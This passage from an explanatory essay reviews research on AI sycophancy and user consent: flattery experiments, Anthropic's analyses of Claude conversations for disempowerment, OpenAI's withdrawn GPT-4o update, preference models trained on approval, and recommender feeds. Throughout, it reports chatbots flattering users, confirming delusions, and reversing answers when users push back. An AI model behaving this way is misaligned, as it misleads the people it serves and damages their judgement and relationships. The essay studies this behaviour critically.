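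Batista and Griffiths tested this with 557 people and a classic puzzle. Participants saw the numbers 2-4-6 and had to guess the rule behind them, which was that all three were even. In each of three rounds, they guessed the rule and said how sure they were. Between rounds, a chatbot gave them another sequence. Someone who guessed "increases by two" might get 8-10-12, which fits the guess, or 2-8-14, which fits the rule but not the guess.

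| Chatbot's behaviour | Found the rule | Change in confidence (points out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Sequences that broke the user's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Sequences that fitted the user's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Ordinary GPT-5.1 | 5.9% | +5.4 |

The ordinary chatbot, which had no instruction to please anyone, behaved much like the one told to confirm people's guesses. More people dropped out of the group with random numbers than out of the others, which may have inflated that group's success rate, but the gap in success rates is too large for dropout to explain. The reason for the ordinary chatbot's behavior is less certain. A language model might continue 2-4-6 with 8-10-12 because that is the obvious next sequence, and the researchers list this kind of coherence as a possible explanation alongside training on user ratings.

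Chandra and colleagues simulated longer conversations about a yes-or-no question, using the same 60% and 40% as the worked example. They ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy and counted how often a perfectly rational user reached 99% confidence in the false answer. This almost never happened with an impartial chatbot. It became significantly more common when one reply in ten was sycophantic. When every reply was sycophantic, half of the users reached that level of confidence.

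Forbidding the simulated chatbot to say anything false reduced the problem but did not remove it, because the chatbot could still choose which facts to mention. This matters for consent, since a user who checked every statement would find no errors. However, the simulated user has no other source of information, whereas most people can ask a friend.

### Quarrels and apologies

Cheng and colleagues studied how flattery affects people in a conflict, in three experiments with 2,405 people in the US. The latest version of their paper, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, appeared in *Science* in March 2026. In two of the experiments, participants imagined themselves in a dispute where Reddit users had judged them to be at fault, and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their conduct. In the third, 800 people talked to a chatbot for eight rounds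 about a real conflict from their past.

| Experiment | Belief in being right, flattering vs critical | Willingness to repair, flattering vs critical |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, with warm or machine-like replies | +62% | −28% |
| Imagined dispute, with replies labelled human or AI | +43% | −21% |
| Real conflict, live conversation | +25% | −10% |

Repair meant apologising, trying to improve the situation or changing one's own behaviour. When participants wrote to the other person, 75% of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received flattery. Participants also rated the flattering replies higher, trusted the flattering assistant slightly more and were 13% more inclined to use it again.

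These figures all compare approval with criticism. Cheng and colleagues had no neutral group, because participants often took neutral replies as approval. Some of the difference may come from criticism making people more apologetic, so the results don't show how far flattery moved them from their starting views. Some participants in the real conflicts may also have been right, in which case the flattering assistant was correct to support them.

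A later experiment did use a neutral assistant. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports that among 1,099 people, one flattering conversation did not make them blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. Blaming someone else is different from feeling in the right, so both results can be true, but the later one is a reason not to attribute the whole 25% to flattery.

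In the experiment with human and AI labels, Cheng and colleagues found that flattery had a larger effect on participants who saw the adviser as more objective, which closely fits the Bayesian account. Many participants described the flattering models as "objective", "fair" or "honest". They had overestimated the models' independence, which is the mistake in the worked example.

#### When a flattering assistant still helps

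The strongest evidence against general alarm about flattery comes from *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026). In the experiment, 1,510 Americans each made ten decisions from a set of thirty, such as how to invest money, how much to share with a stranger, or how to estimate a tax bill. They said which way they were leaning, sometimes talked to a chatbot, and then decided. If flattery reinforces beliefs, people leaning in opposite directions should have moved further apart.

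The views of people who used the chatbot moved closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations, although 62% of the considerations it raised supported the person's initial leaning. Of 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82% had predicted the opposite. The views probably converged because the other 38% of considerations were ones people had overlooked. People who used the chatbot also made smaller errors on questions with a correct answer.

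When the chatbot was also told to help people feel confident in their leaning, the share of supporting considerations rose to 77%. The convergence disappeared, but people did not move significantly further apart than those who had no chatbot. This version raised people's certainty more than the ordinary version did and seemed to reduce their errors less.

Most of these decisions had little to do with anyone's self-image. Conlon and Schwardmann acknowledge that flattery may do more harm where identity or ego is involved, as in a quarrel with a partner. Their study is good evidence that a biased adviser can be better than none, so a user who accepts some flattery in exchange for information may be choosing sensibly. To make that choice knowingly, the user would need some idea of how biased the adviser is.

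### Who chose the flattering assistant

The 1,099-person experiment supplemented five preregistered studies covering 3,075 people and 12,766 conversations. In the last of these five, 500 people described a personal problem and had a short conversation with each of three unlabelled versions of GPT-4o. One affirmed their views, one stayed neutral and one challenged them. When asked which they would most want to continue talking to, 54.6% chose the version that affirmed their views, compared with the third expected by chance.

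Those who chose the flattering version were more likely than the others to say that it understood them best, and more likely than those who chose the challenging version to say that it was easiest to talk to. They were no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice. People who preferred the challenging version more often said that its advice was the most objective. Users therefore seem to have chosen between different benefits, and many who chose flattery did not claim to be getting better judgement.

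In the first of the five studies, 228 people said they wanted emotional support and validation far more from someone close to them than from a chatbot. In the second, 391 people talked to either the flattering or the neutral version of a chatbot, and those who got the flattering one rated it higher on both emotional support and validation. People who say beforehand that they don't look to a chatbot for reassurance may still enjoy getting it, so their choice of a flattering chatbot is a poor guide to what they had intended to accept.

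Users' taste for flattery also has limits. Conlon and Schwardmann asked participants after each conversation whether they wanted the same chatbot again, and acted on the answers of a random few. About 65% said yes, but the figure was 1.5 percentage points lower for the more flattering version, a difference of borderline statistical significance. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* reports a similar pattern in ratings. In one study, 200 people discussed policy questions with an assistant, and in another, 198 got feedback on emails they had written. Participants rated an assistant told to put accuracy first as less respectful and less satisfying than an ordinary one, but did not rate a more flattering assistant any higher than the ordinary one.

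The ordinary assistant in that comparison was quite agreeable. On one test it agreed with users' stated views 71.7% of the time, compared with 54.8% for the accurate assistant and 89.5% for the most flattering one. When a simulated user kept disputing its answers to factual questions, its accuracy was 59.6%, compared with 81.9% for the accurate assistant and 8.7% for the most flattering one. People who use an ordinary assistant are therefore getting a good deal of flattery without having chosen it over an alternative.

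Agreeable replies are not always misleading. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) re-examined three collections of human judgements about chatbot replies. The preferred replies were only somewhat more validating on average, and the largest differences often occurred where agreement was appropriate.

### Three weeks of agreement

In the longest of the five studies, researchers assigned 1,364 Americans to a flattering, neutral or challenging assistant, or to no assistant. Those with an assistant had twelve conversations over three weeks, on topics such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The researchers chose situations in which the person might be acting unwisely, so that agreement could do some harm.

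By the end, people with the flattering assistant were nearly as inclined to take personal problems to it as to close friends and family. The gap was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale than among people with the neutral assistant. The group with the flattering assistant also felt almost as well understood by it as by the people in their lives. That difference was 0.13 points, compared with 0.56 in the neutral group.

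Participants who used a flattering assistant rated their satisfaction with real-world social interactions at 5.51 out of 7 on average, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group. They did not spend less time with other people or feel less understood by them. The researchers suggest that people find human conversation less satisfying by comparison because being understood by the assistant takes no effort. A separate study of 592 people had similar results. After a single flattering conversation, participants expected to need slightly more effort to make a friend, relative or partner understand the same problem, and felt less need to discuss it further.

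These effects are small, and the satisfaction result comes from a measure that the researchers had registered as exploratory. That result is also a difference from the neutral group, which doesn't by itself show that anyone's satisfaction fell. But people can't easily consent to harm to their friendships when it appears only over weeks and outside the conversation. Someone who enjoys each session may never connect the assistant with finding their friends a little more tiring. Participants also hadn't chosen their assistant, so the study doesn't show whether people who pick a flattering one would experience the same change.

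### Whether knowing about the flattery helps

Chandra and colleagues also simulated a rational user who knows that the chatbot may be sycophantic and estimates how sycophantic it is during the conversation. This user reached false certainty much less often. When most replies were sycophantic, the user easily detected the pattern and stopped trusting the chatbot. When between a tenth and half of the replies were sycophantic, the user still spiralled into false belief more often than with an impartial chatbot, because the replies were useful often enough to deserve some trust. A chatbot that flattered by selecting true facts was even harder to detect.

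Economists call a version of this problem Bayesian persuasion. A prosecutor who chooses which investigations to run can raise the conviction rate even if the judge knows exactly what the prosecutor is doing, because the judge still has to decide the case with the selected evidence. Similarly, a user may know that an assistant flatters people but be unable to tell whether a particular agreement is flattery.

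Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested warnings on 2,610 people in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*. Everyone discussed a real personal conflict with a chatbot instructed to treat their conduct as reasonable. Some saw no label, and some saw a banner that only identified the chatbot as AI, which made no detectable difference. Others saw a banner warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong. One version of this banner added a sentence about harm to relationships and well-being.

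The explicit warnings slightly lowered people's trust in the chatbot and their stated likelihood of returning to it. The warnings did not significantly reduce people's belief that they were in the right or increase their willingness to repair the conflict. The researchers conclude that warnings change how people see the assistant but not its influence on them.

The results support a more cautious conclusion. The warnings reduced trust by between 0.11 and 0.18 standard deviations, and belief in being right by 0.08 or 0.09. The estimates for belief in being right are compatible with no effect, but also with a reduction of about 0.2, more than the 0.15 the researchers had set beforehand as the smallest effect worth detecting. The evidence that warnings fail is firmer for repair, where the stronger warning almost certainly had no effect as large as 0.15. Because every participant had the flattering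 chatbot, the experiment also can't show what share of its influence the warnings removed.

These warnings still look weaker than Orchinik and Rand's notice about political chatbots, which reduced persuasion by nearly half. One reason may be that a voter who learns that a chatbot is arguing for a fixed position can discount its arguments for that position, but someone told that an assistant "may agree" with them even when they are wrong still has to work out whether they are wrong, which is what they wanted the assistant's help with. Ibrahim and colleagues offer other explanations, including that people think such warnings apply to others and that people still feel understood despite the warning.

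Knowing that advice comes from a machine does not protect people much from flattery either. In the second experiment by Cheng and colleagues, people trusted a reply less when they believed an AI had written it, but flattery changed their judgement of the dispute about as much as when they believed a person had written it.

*User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) collected comments from users who had noticed the flattery themselves. Some stopped conversing with the assistant and used it only for practical tasks. One wrote that "out of loneliness, you begin accepting it", and others held users responsible. Users who accept flattery they have noticed give better informed consent than most, but it is doubtful how voluntary that consent is when they are lonely and have nobody else to talk to.

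### Accepting the tone and accepting the distortion

A person who tries several assistants and freely picks the flattering one gets both a pleasant tone and a distorted picture of their situation. If that choice is consent to both, it seems condescending for researchers to object, but the user can judge the tone much more easily than the distortion.

Users can see an assistant's tone in every reply, so they know roughly what to expect next time and can leave if they dislike it. Choosing an assistant for its tone therefore meets the ordinary conditions for consent, at least for a competent adult with other people to talk to. But a flattering assistant also distorts the discussion by leaving out objections, and it would have supported the opposite view just as warmly. Users can't see either of these things in the conversation. The 54.6% who chose the flattering assistant had not been told how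 it differed from the others, so their choice can't show that they accepted being misled.

*Alignment Without Understanding* (2025) makes a related distinction between informational, cognitive and affective sycophancy, and experiments suggest that the pleasant and misleading parts can have separate effects. Cheng and colleagues found that people's belief in being right and their willingness to repair depended on whether a reply endorsed their conduct. Making replies warm and human-like rather than neutral and machine-like had no significant effect on either. Conlon and Schwardmann found that the balance of arguments predicted people's choices better than the amount of flattery did. In the number puzzle, a chatbot told to praise people's thinking did not hold them back more than an ordinary one, and 11.8% of those who used the praising chatbot found the rule.

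In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) studied political conversations in three experiments with 3,285 people. According to PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average*, the researchers attributed people's enjoyment of the conversations to validation and warned of a "preference for and blindness to sycophantic AI". People who don't notice the sycophancy can consent to the conversation but not to its effect on their opinions.

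A defender of the user's choice could fairly object that agreement is part of what people want. Those who said the flattering assistant "understood me best" may have meant that it took their side, and they might not have felt understood by a warm assistant that doubted their story. Someone who types "I just need you on my side tonight" after a quarrel has asked for one-sided comfort and knows that they are getting it. But their consent to that comfort doesn't cover the assistant's verdict on their partner if, a week later, they use that verdict to decide whether to move out.

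Researchers could find out whether a user has accepted the assistant's tone or its distortion. After the user has chosen the flattering assistant, they could show the user how it replies when the same quarrel is described from the partner's side. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* used paired accounts of this kind to test models, but not to inform users. If the assistant backs both sides, the researchers could ask whether the user still wants it and how sure the user now is about the quarrel. A user who keeps the assistant but becomes much less sure had accepted the tone but not the distortion. A user who stays just as sure may have good evidence of their own, so the researchers would also need to ask what the user now bases the belief on.

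## Records of real conversations with assistants

In the flattery experiments, researchers chose the assistant and usually the topic. Records of ordinary conversations show what people ask for when nobody has given them a task, and how they respond to the answers. But these records have no comparison group, so they can't show what the same people would have believed or done without the assistant.

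For *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma and colleagues sampled 1,499,397 consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for "situational disempowerment", in which a person's beliefs become inaccurate, their value judgements stop reflecting what they really value, or their actions no longer fit their values.

All three could happen to someone who asks Claude whether their partner is being manipulative, an example from Anthropic's summary of the study. If Claude agrees without question, the person may end up misunderstanding the relationship. If it tells them to put self-protection ahead of communication, they may adopt a priority that isn't their own. If it drafts a confrontational message, they may send something they would never have written.

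A transcript seldom shows what a person values, so Sharma and colleagues mostly rated the potential for disempowerment, or whether a conversation was of a kind that could lead to it. They looked separately for signs that disempowerment had happened. They also rated four amplifying factors, which they expected to make disempowerment more likely without amounting to it. These were authority projection (treating the assistant as a superior), attachment, reliance and dependency, and vulnerability (such as being isolated or in a crisis). They did not count deferring to the assistant as disempowerment in itself. They accept that adults sometimes choose to defer, and worry most about deference without informed consent or safeguards.

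### From 1.5 million conversations to a rate

To protect privacy, language models read the conversations. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, first screened out purely technical work, simple factual questions and conversations with malicious users, leaving 110,233 conversations. The larger Claude Opus 4.5 rated each of these from "none" to "severe" on the three kinds of distortion and the four amplifying factors. Where it found moderate or severe potential for distortion, it also checked for signs of actual distortion. It then wrote short descriptions of what the user and the assistant had done. Similar descriptions were grouped, and the researchers studied summaries of the groups.

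| What may be distorted | Example of severe potential | Severe | Moderate or severe | Signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | The assistant confirms a delusion | 0.076% | 0.48% | 0.048% |
| Value judgements | The user systematically hands over moral judgement | 0.05% | 0.53% | None found |
| Actions | The user hands over many decisions in different areas of life | 0.02% | 0.88% | 0.018% |

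The rates were much higher for personal topics. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind (a chart in Anthropic's summary shows nearer 9.5%), compared with under 1% of those on software development, the most common use. Severe vulnerability appeared in about one conversation in 300. Even the rare categories involve many people, since a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for distorted beliefs.

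### Rare events and imperfect raters

To check the ratings, one person labelled 50 conversations on all seven scales, giving 350 labels. Opus 4.5 matched 74% of them exactly and came within one level of 96%. The second figure is less impressive than it sounds because the scales have only four levels, so a rater that always answered "mild" would be within one level of every label except "severe". In a separate test, the screening model discarded about 12% of the conversations that the full ratings would have marked as moderate or severe on at least one scale, which would make the published rates somewhat too low.

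False alarms could push the rates in the other direction. Suppose that severe potential for distorted beliefs really occurs in 0.05% of conversations, and that the rater catches 90% of these cases but also wrongly flags 0.03% of the other conversations. The measured rate would be

$$0.9 \times 0.05\% + 0.03\% \approx 0.075\%,$$

almost exactly the published figure, yet 40% of the flagged conversations would be false alarms. Fifty labelled conversations can't rule this out, because they are far too few to detect an error that happens three times in ten thousand. A footnote in OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) compares the problem to testing for a rare disease, where even an accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

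Hand-checking in another study shows the worry is realistic. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, used a language model to search the chat histories of 19 people for 28 kinds of behaviour. Two of the researchers read every message flagged for the most sensitive kinds. They confirmed 69 of 81 messages flagged for suicidal thoughts, but only 82 of 133 flagged for violent thoughts.

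Sharma and colleagues found an odder error in their own ratings. The authority projection category was meant to capture users who treat the assistant as their superior, but in many of the flagged conversations users did the reverse and made Claude call them "Master". The researchers warn against treating their rates as precise, and it seems safest to take them as orders of magnitude.

### Users who ask for a verdict

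In most of the flagged conversations, users had asked for the response they got, with prompts like "am I wrong?", "what should I do?" or "write this for me", and they usually accepted it. In one group of conversations, Claude wrote romantic messages over 50 to 100 or more exchanges, with emojis and instructions to wait three or four hours before replying. Users sent the messages with few or no changes and came back for the next one.

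In conversations where beliefs were at stake, Claude's most common problem was validating what the user already thought. It rarely made things up. Its verdicts were most often about what was going on in someone else's mind, which neither Claude nor the user could check. Conversations about beliefs tended to escalate as users built on each confirmation. Those about moral judgements more often stayed at the same intensity, with users asking for one verdict after another on the same situation.

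Anthropic concludes that users "are not being passively manipulated" and that they voluntarily cede their judgement to the assistant, which goes along with it. If that is right, this behaviour looks much more like consent than late-night scrolling by someone who had asked to receive nothing after nine o'clock.

But the method partly guarantees this finding. The scales for value judgements and actions rate how far the user hands over judgements and decisions, so people in highly rated conversations would be expected to ask for verdicts and scripts. The method also helps explain why pushback was rare, because the screening instructions list questioning or correcting the assistant as a sign of healthy use, and the description of severe belief distortion mentions a user who rarely or never pushes back. The evidence of active seeking is strongest for beliefs, because that scale mainly rates what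 the assistant says. Even there, the evidence describes the flagged conversations and not users in general.

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) reports a different pattern of pushback in a broader sample. The study started with a million conversations from March and April 2026, narrowed them to about 639,000 from separate users, and found some 38,000 in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. Just over half of these were about health or careers, and 12% were about relationships. Users pushed back in 21% of the relationship conversations and, on average, in 15% of conversations on other subjects.

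An automatic grader found sycophancy in 9% of guidance conversations overall, 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Sycophancy was more common when users pushed back (18%) than when they didn't (9%). Anthropic's explanation is that it is hard for a model trained to be helpful and empathetic to stay neutral when users push back and give only their own side. In one conversation, a user asked whether their texts were clingy and objected to the answer, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 then switched its answer back and forth.

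The link between pushback and sycophancy could have other causes, such as long conversations giving more opportunity for both. But it shows why pushback is a poor measure of resistance to steering. In the puzzle experiments, a user who rejected the chatbot's wrong answer was resisting its influence, but a user who rejects a frank answer about their texts may be pressing the assistant to flatter them. A user who never objects may have received the flattering answer straight away.

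How far a request counts as consent also depends on what the user can inspect. Someone who asks for a breakup message can read every word before sending it, so they know much of what they are accepting, though they may misjudge how their partner will take it. Someone who asks whether their partner is a narcissist can check much less of the answer.

### Agency, vulnerability or both

A person who describes a problem, asks a clear question and acts on the answer is exercising agency in an ordinary sense, but people often ask to be told what to do when they are least able to judge the answer. In the sample of Claude conversations, both the potential for disempowerment and signs of actual distortion mostly rose with the severity of each amplifying factor, including vulnerability.

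Some of that association may come from how the ratings were made. The same model rated both the user's vulnerability and the potential for distortion from the same transcript, so a user's account of a crisis may raise the distortion rating of an answer that would otherwise look harmless.

*Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories* (Sehgal, Folk and colleagues, 2026) avoids part of this problem by measuring distress separately from the conversations. It uses 187,093 conversations from 766 people who had also completed a standard questionnaire on depression symptoms. People with at least moderate symptoms asked for advice more often, relative to information, than the others did. They had 14.2% of their conversations between 11 p.m. and 5 a.m., compared with 9.7% for the others. In a subset weighted towards health topics, they sought support in 11.3% of conversations,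 about twice the rate of the others.

ChatGPT seemed to agree uncritically slightly more often with people who had more symptoms, but the difference did not persist after the researchers accounted for topic, model and other factors. They conclude that ChatGPT generally does not treat these users differently, and that these users more often bring it the kinds of problem where its agreement matters. Another language model labelled the conversations, and nobody validated its labels, so the details are tentative.

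If distressed people seek more, seeking is weak evidence that someone was, or wasn't, in a good position to consent. Sehgal and colleagues tried to predict from people's language who had at least moderate symptoms of depression. Given one person from each group, their best model would rank the pair correctly about 59% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. People with symptoms of depression are also usually still competent to decide whether to send a text.

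Seeking can therefore reflect both agency and vulnerability. It is good evidence that the user wanted an answer, but much weaker evidence that they had the information or competence to accept what came with it. Voluntariness also depends partly on the user's alternatives, which transcripts show only in part. In the guidance study, 22% of people mentioned having sought support elsewhere, and some said they had turned to Claude because they could not reach or afford a professional. Among the Claude users whom Sharma and colleagues rated as moderately or severely reliant, about a quarter appeared to have no working support from other people. Someone in that position may choose the assistant deliberately but have very few alternatives.

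A more direct test would follow the same person over time. If someone asks for verdicts on their relationship only during bad weeks and decides for themselves in better ones, their requests are a poor guide to how much judgement they want to hand over. Requests that continue in the same way all year are harder to dismiss as a product of distress.

### What a thumbs-up approves

Claude's users can rate a reply with a thumbs up or down, which also shares the conversation with Anthropic. Sharma and colleagues examined 563,612 rated interactions from October 2024 to November 2025. The overall approval rate was 79.8%, but it was higher for conversations with moderate or severe potential for each of the three kinds of distortion. This fits the experiments in which people preferred a flattering assistant.

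Timing may explain part of the difference. Approval of Claude rose from 75.7% in the first month to 83.7% in October 2025, and flagged conversations also became more common, especially after May 2025. The researchers compared approval of flagged conversations with average approval, both over the whole period. Approval averaged about 83% from June to October 2025, so a group of conversations drawn entirely from those months would score about three points above the overall average even if users felt no differently about them than about other conversations from the same months. Comparing conversations within each month would remove this problem.

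The users who give ratings are also unusual, because many users never click either button and those who do may be reacting to something very good or very bad. The ratings don't show what the same users would have thought of a franker reply. Still, there is no sign in the ratings that users disliked having their suspicions confirmed or their messages written for them, and one would expect some sign if they did.

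Users also usually give a thumbs-up before they see the results of the advice, so it is much weaker than reflective endorsement. It may show only relief or gratitude.

Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs of revealed preference in what people used Claude for. Mental health conversations made up a larger share of rated conversations in months when they had more potential for disempowerment, with a correlation of 0.92. For software development, the correlation was −0.92. But two quantities that both rise over a year will be strongly correlated whatever the reason, and the researchers acknowledge that the pattern could appear even if users disliked disempowerment everywhere.

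### Regret

Approval fell well below average in conversations with signs that the user's actions or value judgements had actually been distorted, but stayed above average where users had adopted false beliefs. At first sight, this suggests that people withdraw approval once they have lived with the consequences, unless they don't realise that anything has gone wrong.

Much of this contrast comes from the definitions. A conversation counted as an actual distortion of action only if it showed that the user did something because of Claude and then expressed regret, resentment or a sense that the act did not reflect their own judgement. The definition for value judgements has a similar requirement. An actual distortion of belief required only that the user had come to hold a false belief more firmly. A user who has just written "you made me do stupid things" is unlikely to click thumbs up, so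 the low approval for actions mostly reflects what users had already said in the conversation.

The result for beliefs is also unsurprising, but it is more informative. Most of these users kept their beliefs, even when they had lost money or damaged relationships, and people don't usually complain about learning something they still think is true. Approval and lack of regret are therefore least reliable as signs of consent when the user has been misinformed, which is when a researcher most needs to know whether the consent was valid.

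Regret has an advantage over approval because the user knows more by then, but it may concern only the result. A patient can regret an operation they validly consented to, and a user can regret a well-considered message because the reply was unkind. The rater's instructions tried to exclude informed choices that merely turned out badly, but they also gave "I sent the email you wrote and it backfired" as an example of the required link between Claude and the regret. That example describes a bad result and doesn't show that the user had surrendered their judgement.

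Other remarks are more useful for studying consent. Users who said of a message that "it wasn't me", or that they should have listened to their own intuition, were disowning the act and not just its outcome. Under the instructions, a user who says they keep coming back to Claude although they know they shouldn't also counts. Like the late-night scroller, that user is conflicted while using the system, regardless of how things turn out.

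Researchers can see all of this only if the user returns to the same conversation and reports it. Someone who sends a message Claude wrote, loses a friend and never mentions it again looks like a satisfied user in the record. Sharma and colleagues therefore think their rates of actual distortion are probably too low. That is likely for actions but less certain for beliefs, because the rater had to decide from one person's account whether a belief was false, and the researchers had only a handful of confirmed examples to test the rater on.

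### Training on approval

Users' approval matters beyond the individual user because companies use it to train assistants. A common method is to build a preference model, a program that learns from human choices between replies and then scores new ones. Training then rewards the assistant for replies that score well. If users approve of replies that distort their judgement, the preference model could score such replies highly, and the assistant could learn to give them.

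Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They had Claude write 3,600 conversations in which a user invites a distorting answer, and kept the 360 most likely to produce one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote 32 replies to each, and another model classified whether each reply supported the distortion. The researchers picked the reply that the preference model scored highest out of *N*, for values of *N* up to 32. The preference model's scores have more influence on the result as *N* increases.

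Suppose a share *p* of the replies to a prompt support the distortion. A preference model that always scored such replies highest would pick one from *N* replies with probability $1-(1-p)^N$, and one that always scored them lowest would do so with probability $p^N$. If *p* is one half and *N* is 4, these probabilities are about 94% and 6%. A model whose scores were unrelated to the distortion would pick such a reply 50% of the time, whatever the value of *N*.

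The real preference model behaved much like the indifferent one. Selecting the replies it scored highest did not change the rate of distortion much. This is better than expected from the raw approval ratings, but training with this model would do little to correct an assistant that already confirms people's suspicions. The judging model was inconsistent, which would partly hide any real preference, and the prompts were artificial.

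The test also depends on what counts as distortion. In one of the published examples, a tired user with a report due has not eaten by the afternoon and asks the assistant to "just decide for me". One reply tells them to eat, take a short break and work for 45 minutes. Another gives nearly the same advice but leaves the decision to the user. The preference model scored the direct reply higher, and the researchers classify that reply as disempowering. Yet the user had asked for a decision, understood the request and risked very little by making it. The direct reply seems to meet the ordinary conditions for consent. An assistant that learned to avoid all such replies would override valid requests as well as dubious ones.

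On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that it began withdrawing three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI explains that it uses thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in training, and that this update "focused too much on short-term feedback". OpenAI promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, which would be a better signal than an immediate rating but would still count a satisfied user with a false belief as a success.

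### Beyond a single conversation

The Claude study treats each conversation separately, so its rates don't show how many people are affected. If users had 20 conversations a week and each conversation had an independent 0.076% chance of severe potential for distorted beliefs, about 1.5% of those users would have at least one such conversation in a given week. These conversations probably cluster among a few people, so the actual share would be smaller. OpenAI counts users and messages instead. It estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users and 0.03% of messages showed signs of heightened emotional attachment, and that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Anthropic's rate for severe attachment, about one conversation in 1,200, uses a different denominator and definition, so the two companies' figures can't show which assistant has the bigger problem.

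A user's full chat history can reveal things that no single conversation does. Moore and colleagues studied 19 people who had exchanged 391,562 messages with chatbots, mostly GPT-4o. The participants or their families reported that the experience had harmed them psychologically. Many were recruited through a support group, and the researchers kept only histories that showed signs of delusion, so the sample can't show how common such cases are. But people can look very willing during conversations that are later reported as harmful. All 19 expressed affection for the chatbot, and one thanked it for being "the best mental lab partner".

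More than 70% of the chatbots' messages in these histories were sycophantic by the researchers' broad definition, which includes summarising what the user has said to show understanding, as a good counsellor also does. More tellingly, conversations went on for more than twice as long on average after either side sent a message expressing romantic interest. The message may have kept the user there, or users who were already absorbed may have been more likely to write or receive one. A company that took the extra length as approval would be repeating the mistake made with the video feed.

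Researchers can fill some of the gaps by asking the users. OpenAI has combined an automated analysis of nearly 40 million ChatGPT interactions with surveys of how users felt about the chatbot. Researchers could use the same design to ask people some weeks later whether they had acted on a piece of advice, still believed it and would want similar advice again.

Replaying real conversations with different models shows the system's part more clearly, because the user's words stay the same and so can't explain differences between the models' answers. In the guidance study, Anthropic's researchers had newer models continue conversations in which older ones had been sycophantic. On relationships, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6. *DelusionEval* (2026) applies a similar method to 677 conversation histories from 18 people who reported delusional spirals, and finds that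 current chatbots still show some of the behaviours linked to these spirals. A replay can't show how the user would have replied to the new answer. Someone given a franker answer might have thought again, argued, or taken the question to another chatbot.

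## Field studies of recommender feeds

A video feed records only users' behaviour, such as how long each clip stayed on the screen, whereas a chat log contains their own words. The recommender has to infer what users want from that behaviour. Researchers have tested how well these inferences match what people want by changing their feeds for weeks at a time and by giving them ways to limit their use.

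### The engagement loop, step by step

Luo, Yao and Zhang's *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) describes one of China's largest short-video apps, where a typical user gets about 400 videos a day, watches about 120 of them for at least five seconds, and spends 1.8 hours in the app.

1. The app logs how long the person watches each video and whether they like or share it. Videos start by themselves, fill the screen and replay until the person swipes, so doing nothing also produces viewing time.
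2. From this history, the system computes an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents the person's tastes.
3. When the person needs more videos, the system narrows billions of them down to several million candidates. For each candidate, it predicts how long this person would watch and how likely they are to like or share it.
4. The system combines the predictions into one score, using weights that reflect the platform's business goals, and sends the 10 to 20 highest-scoring videos to the phone.
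5. The person reacts, the app logs the reactions, and the next predictions change.

Suppose the platform gives a clip one point for each expected second of viewing and 20 points for a like, multiplied by the probability of that like (these weights are invented). A cookery clip with 20 expected seconds and a 30% chance of a like scores 20 + 6 = 26. A clip of two drivers shouting at each other, with 35 expected seconds and a 2% chance of a like, scores 35.4, so the platform shows it first. The platform uses the time of night only to predict what the person will watch. The score doesn't account for the person's plan to stop at ten, because the log doesn't record it.

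In spring 2022, a Chinese app tried to get users to go to bed by showing them short clips in which 28 celebrities said it was late and time to sleep. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the app raised the clips' ranking scores for a randomly chosen tenth of its users, until each had received one. Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others. During the campaign week, late-night use was 14.75% higher in the group with boosted clips, and total use was 2.18% higher. The increase lasted for weeks after the campaign ended.

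The researchers argue that the recommender had been showing some people fewer celebrity videos than they were willing to watch. On this account, the reminders revealed that interest, and the system then showed them more celebrity entertainment. Random assignment provides good evidence that the campaign raised use, but the evidence for the explanation is less direct, such as changes in the mix of videos afterwards. The effect is also surprisingly large for at most one boosted clip per person, so it needs replication. If the explanation is right, the log may look much the same for a viewer who took a singer's advice seriously as for one who simply liked the singer.

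### A user with inconsistent preferences

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, showed how viewing time can mislead even a company that wants only to make its users happy. Their model divides the user into two decision-makers. An impulsive self reacts to whatever is on the screen, while a forward-looking self decides whether a visit is worthwhile. The model has four main quantities:

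- *v* is the average value of a video to the forward-looking self.
- *W* is what the same time would be worth away from the app.
- *q* is the chance, after each video, that the forward-looking self still wants more.
- *p* is the chance that a video hooks the impulsive self, who then watches the next one regardless. Kleinberg and colleagues call this "moreishness".

A visit has two phases. In the first, the user still gets something out of the videos. This phase lasts 1/(1 − *q*) videos on average, and each brings a net gain of *v* − *W*. In the second phase, the user has had enough but stays for as long as each video hooks the impulsive self. This lasts *p*/(1 − *p*) videos on average, and each costs *W*. Adding the phases together gives

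$$\text{expected length} = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}$$

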